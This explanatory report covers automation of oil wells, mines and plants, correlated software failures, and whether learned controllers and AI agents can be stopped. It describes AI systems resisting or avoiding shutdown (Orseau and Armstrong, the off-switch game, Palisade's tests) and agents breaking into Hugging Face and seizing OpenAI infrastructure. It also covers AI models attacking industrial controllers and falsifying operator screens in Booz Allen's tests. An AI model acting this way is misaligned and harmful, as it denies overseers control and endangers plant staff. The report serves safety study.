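In Abu Dhabi, software is taking over much of the daily work of running oil wells. RoboWell, which the state oil company ADNOC developed with the AI company AIQ, adjusts wells that are already producing, unlike closed-loop drilling. Some of the wells need *gas lift*, in which injected gas lightens the oil so that the reservoir's pressure can push it to the surface. Too little gas reduces the flow, and too much is wasteful. According to JPT's *ADNOC Deploys AIQ's RoboWell for Offshore Operations*, RoboWell's algorithms run in the cloud, on remote shared computers.

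ADNOC first used RoboWell onshore in 2023. In 2024 it added 10 wells at the offshore Nasr field and scheduled more than 300 others for the same year. ADNOC's *RoboWell*, a page of its 2024 sustainability report, describes a plan for more than 500 wells. ADNOC's review of 2025 mentions RoboWell but doesn't say how many wells it runs, so the current number is unclear. JPT's *In Abu Dhabi, the Oil and Gas Industry Gets a Glimpse* describes a separate $920 million contract to fit more than 2,000 onshore wells with AI-enabled remote controls by 2027. Those wells shouldn't be counted as autonomous, since a person may still make the decisions.

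ADNOC's performance figures for the offshore system probably came from the onshore field. ADNOC credits the offshore system with saving up to 30 per cent of the lift gas and raising operating efficiency by up to 5 per cent "since its deployment", but an AIQ executive had quoted the same two figures when the companies announced that deployment. World Oil's *Halliburton, AIQ, ADNOC launch AI-enabled autonomous well control solution to maximize production* (2023) had already reported a 30 per cent saving at the onshore field. ADNOC also says that RoboWell makes wells safer, but doesn't support this with a count of incidents.

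China's coal industry is automating on a larger scale. Its open-pit mines had 88 autonomous vehicles in 2020 and more than 4,000 in 2025, according to *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues. The count comes from an official of the China National Coal Association, which is an industry body, not a regulator.

Official counts cover "intelligent" mines, which can still have many people underground. Zhu and Zhou (2026), in *Shanxi speeds up smart coal mines*, report that Shanxi, a major coal province, had 369 of them in November 2025, more than a third of the national total. The national total was therefore below about 1,100. The province aims to have intelligent systems in every mine in normal production by 2027.

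China's national mine safety regulator is encouraging companies to automate further. According to Sxcoal's *China's safety regulator issues guidelines to strengthen work safety* (2026), the regulator's guidelines of 8 September 2026 call for pilot projects in which underground mines operate unmanned and people intervene remotely, and for trials of autonomous haulage in open pits. They also require emergency drills twice a year, but these may teach miners to escape without teaching anyone to run an automated coal face by hand.

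### A time budget

Whether people can replace a failed controller depends on how quickly the process becomes dangerous. Suppose that several wells feed a *separator*, a vessel that divides their output into oil, gas and water. The control software fails and leaves every valve in its last position. Liquid fills the separator, and after 40 minutes it will enter the gas line and wreck a compressor. The times below are invented, except for the 15 minutes for understanding the situation, which is the lower end of Bainbridge's range.

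| Step (minutes) | Operator on site, already running it by hand | Distant operator, remote valve works | Distant operator, someone must close the valve by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Diagnose | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Decide | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Reach the valve | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Close it | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 26 | 60 |

The distant operator succeeds if the remote valve works. If diagnosis takes 30 minutes, the upper end of Bainbridge's range, the total rises to 41 minutes and the operator is a minute too late even though the valve works. Skill loss can therefore use up a safety margin without any change that a valve inspection would find.

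The budget also shows when a plan should not rely on people taking over. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. A process that becomes dangerous within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process. Between these cases, well-practised emergency actions can give operators time to think.

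Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, also accept full automation for tasks such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, provided there are safeguards. For steady operation, they prefer a supervisor who can interrupt the system and take back control. For restoring service after a failure, they want a human to approve each high-consequence action before it is taken. They argue for this scheme but do not test it, and it works only if the supervisor is competent. They therefore call for substantial investment in simulation and exercises.

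### The case for taking people out

Miners who work from an office on the surface are safe from roof falls. Accidents in Chinese coal mines killed almost 250 people in 2022, the most in six years, according to Hayley's *China automating mines to improve safety as coal output grows*. Huawei, which supplies equipment to the Hongliulin mine, says its system cut the number of underground workers there by 18 per cent. The nearby Xiaobaodang mine cut its number by 42 per cent. Even if the danger to each remaining miner stayed the same, a 42 per cent cut should reduce deaths by about the same proportion.

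Evidence that accidents fell is much weaker. A manager at Shanxi's East Surface Mine told Zhu and Zhou that the accident rate had dropped by more than 50 per cent after the mine introduced unmanned operation, but he gave no counts or dates. If a mine averaged four accidents a year, it would have two or fewer in about one year in four by chance alone. Independent figures for automated mines and comparable conventional ones would be much better evidence. The national death toll doesn't show whether automation reduced accidents, because smart coal faces accounted for only about 14 per cent of output and production was growing.

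Automation may also prevent emergencies that people would otherwise have to handle. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi's Adnoc Uses AI to Reduce Unplanned Shutdowns by Half* (2025) reports the chief executive's claim that AI is helping ADNOC halve its sudden stoppages. If that is right, the company's staff are safer but get about half as much practice at handling stoppages.

This trade can still be a good one. Suppose automation saves ten lives a year in a region's mines, but once in 50 years a failure that nobody can handle kills 100 people. Over 50 years, that is 500 lives saved and 100 lost. In such a case it is usually better to keep the automation and pay for practice in handling failures, since sending people back underground would give up the 500 lives saved.

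### The same fault at every site

The calculation changes if many sites can fail together. Suppose 500 wells each have a controller with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, about five controllers fail each year, usually on different days, and a small crew can repair them. Now suppose all 500 run the same software, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a fault that stops every copy. The average is still five failures a year, but all 500 controllers fail on the same day, about once a century. Ten crews that can each visit four wells a day would need nearly two weeks to reach them all.

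Identical programs fail together because they respond the same way to the same input. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two identical navigation computers so that one could take over if the other failed. Their software came from an earlier rocket with a different flight path. Both computers tried to store a number too large for the space the program allowed, and they shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. The rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

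An update can spread a fault to machines that were working properly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty file to Windows computers around the world. Because of an ordinary programming error, CrowdStrike's software tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and the computers crashed. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million machines. Many crashed again each time they started, so they could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair them individually. Repair by hand would be just as slow at remote wells, although most of the computers in this case were not industrial controllers.

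Oil companies have good reason to standardise, because one system is cheaper to maintain and an improvement reaches every site. Gulf News' *ADNOC gets new AI platform, inks three robotics deals at ADIPEC 2025* (2025) describes a single platform that ADNOC is introducing at eight fields to optimise production from thousands of wells. Another platform covers more than 120 drilling rigs and lets each engineer support two to three times as many as before, according to WAM's *ADNOC, SLB deploy AI platform across over 120 drilling rigs* (2026). Engineers can support that many rigs only if the rigs don't all need help at once, and a fault in the shared platform is the most likely reason they would. Neither report describes a failure of this kind.

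An operator who needs 26 minutes to close the first remote valve may need another 21 to diagnose the problem at a second site, decide what to do and act, finishing seven minutes after the 40-minute limit. Recognising that both sites have the same fault would save some of that time.

Local control reduces the danger. JPT reports, using figures from SLB, that devices SLB installed at gas wells in the Haynesville Basin in the United States kept the wells cycling for weeks without a cloud connection. A cloud failure alone would not stop these devices, but they could still share a programming error. Companies can also send an update to a few sites first and wait before sending it to the rest.

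Writing several different programs for the same task gives only limited protection against software faults, because the programs can fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places.

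### Why nobody may order the shutdown

When nobody can run a plant by hand, switching off its automation means shutting down the plant. An operator who distrusts the software that runs a city's gas supply must then either leave it on or cut off the gas. Cutting off the gas causes immediate and certain harm, and people will blame whoever gave the order, whereas harm from leaving the software on is only a possibility until it begins.

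Managers have hesitated to stop production even when they had much less to lose. In July 1988 an explosion set fire to Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. The fire killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms that shared its pipelines could have stopped production after the first explosion, but the people in charge delayed. The manager of one believed he needed permission from shore.

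Operators can order a shutdown even when it does great harm, as they did in Texas in February 2021. Freezing weather disabled power stations, and the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 hertz. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, more generators would have disconnected to avoid damage, and the whole grid might have gone down for weeks. The operators ordered power companies to cut off customers, and the frequency recovered after 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Millions of people lost power in the cold, many of them for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Some of the cuts also stopped equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which made the shortage worse.

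The Texas operators had a measured limit, a prepared procedure and the authority to use it. An operator who only suspects that an AI controller is making poor decisions would have no such limit to justify stopping it. An operator who hesitates for that reason has not yet lost control. Control is lost when stopping the controller would cause the same harm as letting it continue, because no available command would then prevent that harm.

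### Christiano's correlated failure

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, extended this problem from single plants to society in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He was writing about machine learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training, and one risk he described was a "correlated automation failure", in which so many automated systems go wrong together that people can't recover.

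The argument is that some AI systems may learn during training to seek influence. Being useful is a good way to gain influence, so these systems perform well for as long as people can correct or replace them. Meanwhile society automates more of its work, until it could not recover if many systems failed at once. Then a war, cyberattack, natural disaster or other shock puts a few systems in conditions unlike those of their training. They behave badly, which worsens the disruption and exposes other systems to unfamiliar conditions. Systems that had behaved well only because people could replace them no longer have a reason to. Frightened people also make mistakes, and the failures spread.

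Christiano argues that smaller accidents may give no warning, because people may become so good at fixing small failures that no medium-sized one ever occurs to alarm them. This resembles Bainbridge's final irony, with a whole society in place of the operator.

The economist Robin Hanson objected to Christiano's scenario in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He argued that people have long relied on agents, such as lawyers and managers, who know more than they do and have different interests. He saw nothing in economists' research on the resulting losses to suggest that they become catastrophic as agents get smarter. Carlier and Davidson replied in *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?* (2020) that economic models rarely include an agent far more capable than its employer and usually assume enforceable contracts. They concluded that the research offers little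 evidence for or against the scenario.

Hanson's objection applies to the claim about influence-seeking, but shared errors, unfamiliar conditions and unpractised operators could produce a similar cascade without any learned objective. The claim that recovery becomes impossible is weaker. People repaired the computers that CrowdStrike's update had crashed, and Texas restored its power. Real infrastructure also mixes old and new equipment from many suppliers, and much of it still has valves that a person can turn. Standardisation and staff cuts weaken those protections, but nobody has shown how weak they would have to become before a large failure was permanent.

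An operating company can more easily measure its own dependence on automation. It can choose a site where a mistake would do little harm, switch the automation off for a shift while experienced staff stand by, and time how long the regular operators take to bring the process under control. If they take longer than the process allows, the company learns this while it can still switch the automation back on.

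## Learned controllers and AI agents, and why they might not stop

Nearly every controller described so far followed rules that a programmer wrote. A *learned controller*, like the machines in Christiano's scenario, gets its behaviour from training, either on data or by trial and error. A few already run real equipment, supervised by people who can overrule them. Whether a learned system might come to avoid being switched off depends on how it learns, what its training rewards and what it can act on.

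### Learning by trial and reward

An engineer can read the rule in the PLC at the town's water tank that switches the pump off at 80 per cent, and work out what the pump will do at any level. A learned controller contains no such rule. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called a reward after each one. It then adjusts itself to favour actions that led to more reward. The designers write the reward function, the formula that calculates the reward from each result, and leave the program to find the behaviour.

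InnoCube, a German research satellite that weighs 4.2 kilograms, has used both kinds of controller. It turns by changing the speed of three small wheels inside it. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. Its standard controller follows a formula that is roughly

turning force = −(a × pointing error) − (b × rotation rate)

The first term turns the satellite towards its target, and the second slows it down before it overshoots. Engineers chose a and b by hand and can predict the command for any error.

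In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) replaced the formula with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on thousands of adjustable numbers. Once a second, the network takes in 39 values, such as the pointing error, the rotation rate and the wheel speeds, and outputs three wheel commands. During training, it received a large reward for pointing within about 1 degree of the target, a smaller one for getting closer and a penalty for moving away. The last stage of training ran for a billion simulated steps, equal to about 32 years of flight. Nobody can work out what the network does by reading its numbers, as an engineer can with the formula, so the researchers had to test it.

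A reward function can easily omit something its designers care about. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a boat race in which the boat earns 3 points whenever it enters a marked square in the right direction. They wanted the boat to complete laps, but it can earn just as much by moving back and forth over one square. The InnoCube team guarded against this kind of loophole when it strengthened the penalty for fast rotation. It also penalised abrupt changes in the wheel commands, so that the network could not exploit the new penalty by switching the wheels between extremes.

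### A chemical plant, data centres, a satellite and a Mars rover

The best-documented industrial case is a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. ENEOS Materials uses the column to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The liquid in it has to stay near a set level while waste heat replaces as much steam as possible. Conventional automatic control could not do both, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes.

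Yokogawa, a maker of control equipment, trained a controller on a simulator of the column. For six months the controller only recommended settings, which operators reviewed and entered by hand. It then ran the valves itself for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the system after a trial of almost a year, and claimed that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, reports more than four years of operation without problems related to the model. All these figures come from the seller and its customer.

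Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, which would be good evidence that the model tolerates unfamiliar conditions. But according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a new version began running after the shutdown in 2022. The two statements appear to conflict, though they may concern different shutdowns.

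The operators can stop the AI at any time, and the plant's alarms and interlocks work as before. During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they were allowed to stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Like the captain of Deepwater Horizon, they were unsure of their authority to use the stop. If they do stop the AI, the plant returns to what staff call normal operation, which for this column meant people adjusting two valves by hand. After four years, some of them may be out of practice.

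Google gave a learned system direct control of the cooling at several data centres in 2018. An earlier version had only made recommendations to staff, as MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence, then chose the one predicted to use the least energy among those that met its safety constraints. A local control system checked each instruction against its own limits. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional automatic rules at any time. Google reported energy savings of about 30 per cent. These accounts are eight years old, so they are weak evidence of what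 Google runs now.

InnoCube's learned controller first worked in orbit on 30 October 2025, when it turned the satellite to within 1 degree of its target in 114 seconds. Operators can reach InnoCube only while it passes over a ground station, for about 12 minutes at most, so its main protection is the Safety Cage, a run-time monitor, which is a simple program that watches a complex one. If a wheel speed, the rotation rate or another reading passes its limit, the Safety Cage turns the controller off, and the wheels receive no more commands until an operator resets the system. This leaves InnoCube in a safe state because the solar panels on each of its long sides collect enough power even while it tumbles.

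A language model has also planned drives on Mars. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) presents the routes as made without human route planners. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes, for example where ground-level pictures showed sand ripples more clearly. The engineers also tested the commands on a simulated rover before sending them. Claude did not control the rover during the drives, whereas Remote Agent controlled its spacecraft in flight. The rover followed the stored route and used its own navigation software to steer around obstacles.

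| System | What the learned part decides | Who or what can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| ENEOS distillation column | The settings of two valves | Rule-based limits, the plant's interlocks, and operators who can switch it off |
| Google cooling, as of 2018 | Cooling settings every five minutes | A local control system, and operators who can leave AI mode |
| InnoCube | Three wheel commands a second | The Safety Cage, a 15-minute limit on each experiment, and operators during a pass |
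| Perseverance | The route, before the drive | Engineers who can change the plan before sending it |

### Conditions that the training left out

Neural networks tend to do well in conditions between those they were trained on, and badly outside that range. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which a program has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. The test moves the bridge one square from where it was in training, and a program that has only memorised the route walks into the lava.

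Engineers can reduce this danger by varying the conditions during training. Djebko and colleagues varied the simulated satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 per cent about each axis and made its sensors noisier than the real ones. They also allowed for errors of up to 25 per cent in the system that cancels out the satellite's own magnetism. That margin helped when a safety decision left only one of two sets of magnetic coils available for the task.

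But the real wheels also had faults nobody had simulated. After start-up, a wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds, and at low speeds a wheel sometimes failed to respond and then jumped. The network still brought the satellite to its target, though more slowly than in simulation. On 17 December it made the same turn six times, two minutes apart. The real turns took between 44 and 96 seconds to settle, while the researchers' figures imply that the simulated turns took a little under 40. This is encouraging evidence that the network can handle unexpected faults, but the wheels recovered each time, and a permanent failure would have been a much harder test.

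Programs written by people also fail in unforeseen conditions, as one did in 1994 on the longwall with 24 dead sensors. Investigators could read that program and find the retry rule that had moved the shield. If a neural network had been in control, they would have had to recover its inputs from the moment of the accident, run it again and vary the inputs until they understood its response.

### A drifting sensor in a timber kiln

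Gradual changes are often harder to notice than sudden ones. A controller can respond when deposits slowly narrow a pipe, because the pressure readings change too. But if the pressure sensor itself slowly drifts, its readings become false, and a controller that relies on them can do damage while every screen looks normal.

RISE, a Swedish research institute, tested AI agents in a simulated sawmill. The agents' job was to monitor a timber-drying kiln and diagnose faults, and they could request actions within fixed limits. When a moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings, none of the AI models identified the fault, according to Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine. The false readings led to damaged timber in the simulation, and no alarm went off.

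Such a fault is easy to miss. Suppose that the timber should dry to 12 per cent moisture, and that the sensor's reading drifts upwards by 0.1 percentage points an hour. After 40 hours the sensor reads 16 per cent when the timber is already at 12, so the kiln keeps drying it and the wood cracks. Each reading is plausible, and the drift from one to the next is smaller than ordinary noise. Finding the fault requires comparing the readings with independent evidence, such as a second sensor, the weight of the timber or the drying time of similar loads.

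The article does not name the models or compare them with an experienced kiln operator or a conventional fault-detection program. The test therefore shows that these agents could not be trusted to watch the kiln alone, but it does not show that they were worse than the alternatives. An ordinary alarm with a fixed limit could easily have missed the same drift.

RISE sees a lack of context as a central problem. A temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a kiln but may indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. The institute is working on ways to label industrial data with what each sensor measures, where it is and which values are reasonable. Such labels should help an agent recognise a reading that is implausible for its location, but would help less with a drift that stays within the reasonable range.

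The InnoCube experiments had a milder form of the same weakness. The satellite estimated its orientation only by adding up gyroscope readings, and the researchers used the same readings to judge the network's accuracy. A slow drift in the gyroscope would have turned the satellite away from its true target without showing up in the results. The researchers accepted this because they were testing the network's steering, not the accuracy of the satellite's orientation estimate.

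### When a stop counts as a loss

A system can miss a fault without doing anything to avoid being stopped. The usual argument that some systems might try to avoid it is that a machine can't achieve its objective once someone has switched it off, so staying on helps with almost any objective. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Others have replied that a machine has no reason to resist unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself.

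In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong showed that whether an agent learns to avoid being shut down can depend on a detail of its learning rule. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. Going outside then earns 0.5 on average, so the person unintentionally teaches a robot that learns from this average to stay inside.

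Two standard learning rules treat such an interruption differently. Both estimate the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of what follows:

- *Q-learning:* reward + γ × the value of the best next action
- *Sarsa:* reward + γ × the value of the next action actually taken

The factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a valve controller reaches a point where continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, and an operator forces it to stop half the time. Ignoring γ, Q-learning values that point at 10, because continuing is still the best action. Sarsa values it at 5, the average of the two outcomes. If another way of running the plant is worth 7, the Sarsa controller learns to choose it and so avoids the point where the operator intervenes, while the Q-learning controller still chooses the option it values at 10.

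Orseau and Armstrong call a system *safely interruptible* if, roughly, it still learns to behave as though nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning can have this property and that Sarsa lacks it. A small change gives Sarsa the property. After an interruption, its learning rule uses an action the controller would have chosen instead of the one the operator forced on it.

The proof has two conditions that matter in practice. First, the interruption has to replace the controller's action, so that the learning rule can disregard it. Leike and colleagues built a case where this condition fails. To reach its goal, a robot has to cross a square that has a 50% chance of trapping it until the end of the run, but a detour to a button lets it disable the trap. The robot earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. Suppose the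 direct route takes 7 steps and the detour 13. The direct route earns 43 points half the time and loses 100 the other half, for an average of −28.5, while the detour always earns 37. Any learning rule that maximises this reward, including Q-learning, therefore favours pressing the button.

Second, the system has to keep exploring. A controller that operators always stop at the same point never learns what lies beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the system ignore some stop commands, and fewer as learning continues. On one of their schedules, it may still ignore 1 per cent of them after 10,000 visits to the same situation, which would be unacceptable in an emergency stop. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) also notes that the method needs a slow schedule, and proposes moving an interrupted system into a simulation where it appears to keep earning reward. Operators can then stop the system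 every time, but only by feeding the controller false information.

A simpler solution is to finish the learning before the controller touches the real machine. InnoCube's network was trained entirely on the ground, and Yokogawa trained the ENEOS controller on a simulator. Stopping a controller that no longer learns cannot teach it to avoid stops. This matters for InnoCube because its network was trained with a policy gradient method, and Leike and colleagues list policy gradient methods among those that are not safely interruptible without modification.

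InnoCube's network learned to avoid being switched off, but only by avoiding the fast rotation that triggers the Safety Cage, which is good control. Its final training penalised rotation faster than 10 degrees a second, and the Safety Cage activates at 20. This training encouraged the network to stay well below the limit, as the satellite's operators wanted. The network has no output that could raise the limit or disable the Safety Cage. The worry is about systems that interfere with the stop in ways like these.

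### The off-switch game

Designers could also try to build a machine whose objective gives it a reason to accept a stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a robot that is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

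Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot puts an 80 per cent chance on the action being worth +10 to the human and a 20 per cent chance on its being worth −20. Its choices then have these expected values:

- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a human who never makes a mistake: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is best because the human blocks the action only when it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful. The human's decision whether to use the off switch gives the robot information it lacks.

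Real people make mistakes. If the human errs with probability e, and is equally likely to block a good action and to allow a bad one, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

At e = 1/3 this equals 4, so waiting no longer has an advantage. If the human errs more often than that, acting without permission does more good by the robot's own estimate. The same kind of comparison determined when an automatic system should overrule a pilot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool.

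The threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. An error rate of 2 per cent is enough to make waiting the worse choice. People most need the switch when the robot is wrongly confident, but a robot in that state reaches the same conclusion.

Equal error rates are a simplification, and people may well be more careful when more is at stake. If the human wrongly blocks the good action 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12 per cent of the time, waiting in the first example is worth about 5.4, which is still more than acting is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a particular formula for this pattern of error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any pattern of error and any beliefs, on the grounds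 that the original assumptions are typically unrealistic.

The larger difficulty is that existing controllers do not resemble the robot in the game. The ENEOS controller learned from a reward function that engineers wrote, and the published descriptions do not suggest that it accounts for possible errors in that function. In the game, a robot that is certain its objective is correct has an incentive to disable its off switch unless the human is perfectly rational. The ENEOS controller remains easy to stop because it controls only two valves and cannot reach the switch. The game also assumes that the robot can wait without harm, but in a plant that becomes dangerous within seconds, waiting for a person can be the worst option.

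### AI agents and the stop command

An AI agent built on a language model can read an instruction to stop, and it may have tools that could keep it from taking effect. In tests published in 2025 by Palisade Research, an American non-profit, some language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown that would have cut their task short, even when they were instructed to allow it. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI described its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve a test.

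Neither case requires a desire to survive. The shutdown tests fit the coffee argument, since a model that has learned to finish tasks may treat a shutdown as another obstacle. But the tests were artificial, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The break-in was mainly a failure of detection. Hindustan Times dates the break-in to 11–13 July and OpenAI's detection of suspicious activity to 19 July. Even a perfect off switch would not have helped during the break-in if nobody at OpenAI knew it was needed.

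Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, said that the agents had also taken control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. If he is right, the agents controlled part of the system that OpenAI would have used to stop them, so late discovery was not its only problem. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, above its previous peak of 10.5 in March. The count covers many kinds of reported incidents, so it does not show how often systems resisted being stopped.

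Other researchers reject the idea that the machine rebels. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury argued in Zee News that calls for a big off switch let the industry avoid the structural problem of companies giving agents tools and credentials the agents do not need. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil blamed the company, as Tucker and colleagues do.

Chowdhury shares part of the original worry. She accepts that systems trained to complete goals may treat instructions to stop as obstacles and try to bypass them, and she calls this "a design and training problem". Much of the disagreement is therefore about remedies. Removing unnecessary credentials limits the harm an agent can do, whatever the reason for its behaviour, and a company can do this without solving any theoretical problem in machine learning. It helps less when the job requires broad access, as maintaining a control system's software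 would. An agent doing that job would also need either better training or a stop mechanism it cannot access.

A narrow plant controller could learn to avoid being switched off even if it has no concept of it, though people often argue otherwise. InnoCube's network has no such concept, since none of its 39 inputs represents an operator or a switch and its outputs reach only three wheels, but that is not what makes it safe to stop. The robot that learned to stay out of the rain had no concept of being switched off either, and it still learned to avoid the place where that happened. A company could teach the same habit to a controller with two valves if it let the controller go on learning during live operation and counted every operator intervention as lost production.

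## Control taken over by intruders

Operators can lose control of a controller that has no tendency to resist them, because someone else is giving it commands. Many PLCs do not check who sent a command, so an intruder who gets into the command path has much the same power as the operator. Even with the pump, PLC and network at the town's water tank all working as designed, an intruder could raise the level at which the pump stops while the operator's screen shows a steady 60 per cent.

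Disconnecting the site from the network would shut the intruder out, but it would also cut off an operator forty kilometres away. Regaining control therefore usually requires a person at the site, manual controls there, and a way to check that the PLC still holds the right program.

### Natanz and the Ukrainian power companies

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate its isotopes. Stuxnet changed the speed of the motors so that the machines failed, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the plant replaced about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. At a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing 15 years after the discovery,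 the opening speaker said that people regard Stuxnet as the world's first digital weapon.

The operators at Natanz could probably have limited the damage by stopping the centrifuges, but they saw no reason to. This was mainly a loss of view, as at Three Mile Island, but here intruders had caused it deliberately. Centrifuges of that type also broke often without sabotage, so the staff had an innocent explanation for the failures.

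On 23 December 2015, intruders used the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine to open circuit breakers at substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Staff at one company watched the cursor move across a screen but could not control it with their own mouse. The intruders also disabled equipment that carried commands to the substations, so removing them from the network would not have restored remote control.

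Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The control systems took much longer to repair. Two months later, the US government reported in an alert that all three companies were still working under constraints.

Power returned quickly because crews could close the breakers by hand and knew how to do it. A company lacking either the manual breakers or the trained crews would probably have been without power for much longer after the same attack.

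Neither attack involved AI, and both took a lot of preparation. The intruders in Ukraine had been inside the companies' office networks for at least six months.

### Booz Allen's test factory

The American consulting and technology firm Booz Allen Hamilton has tested how well AI models can attack industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes an isolated network in Chantilly, Virginia, built to resemble a factory. It had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models met all eight objectives the firm set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control network in just over 16 minutes.

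The firm published its report on 6 October 2026, according to Infocom, a Greek technology news site. It used two models from leading developers but did not name them. Its staff told the models which parts of the network to work in and gave them general directions, but no engineering documents or specialist guidance. The models needed human approval before exploiting any weakness or taking any action with a physical effect.

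Because of that approval, the tests are not evidence of fully autonomous attacks. It is also unclear whether the 16 minutes includes time spent waiting for a person. Even so, a defender as slow as the distant operator in the earlier time budget, who needed 26 minutes, would have finished too late.

The most serious weakness was a gateway in the SCADA system with open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC the models had identified. A model that had reached the gateway recognised that it could send commands to the controllers and also "make the operator screens lie". Its first attempt to take over the control room's display changed nothing, but it later succeeded. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model only inferred that it could falsify process readings, and that the test did not show false readings deceiving an operator.

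Combining the two would have an effect similar to Stuxnet's and make recovery harder, because the owner would not know which records to believe. Eurasia Review gives the example of a factory that still runs but whose parts nobody will accept, since the temperatures and pressures recorded during production may be false. It proposes keeping production measurements that are independent of the control system.

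One model also found a protective relay, a device that trips a circuit breaker when it senses an electrical fault. The model flagged the relay as critical to safety and worked out a way that might have let it take control of the device. Help Net Security describes this only as a possible path, not as something the model did. Human intruders had reached the safety system of a real plant in 2017.

### What slowed the models

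Firewalls, security software on individual computers and the division of the network into zones delayed or blocked some of the models' actions, and sometimes flagged them as unusual. One controller at first rejected a stop command. In another run, a local-control setting blocked a remote command to start a motor.

Leaving machines under local control makes them harder to attack remotely, but it can also block a legitimate operator's remote stop command. The setting suits equipment that people rarely need to command from a distance, but not a pump whose nearest operator is an hour's drive away.

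The models often got past an obstacle by trying another method or route. They were harder to notice once they used the industrial equipment's ordinary commands and trusted connections, because their traffic then looked like normal operation. Booz Allen therefore recommends watching for changes to controllers and processes, as well as the usual measures, such as restricting remote access and replacing default passwords. A plant that has removed an intruder may still not know what its controllers will do next unless it has a trustworthy copy of their programs, settings and operator screens. Booz Allen advises plants to keep tested copies of these and to practise restoring them.

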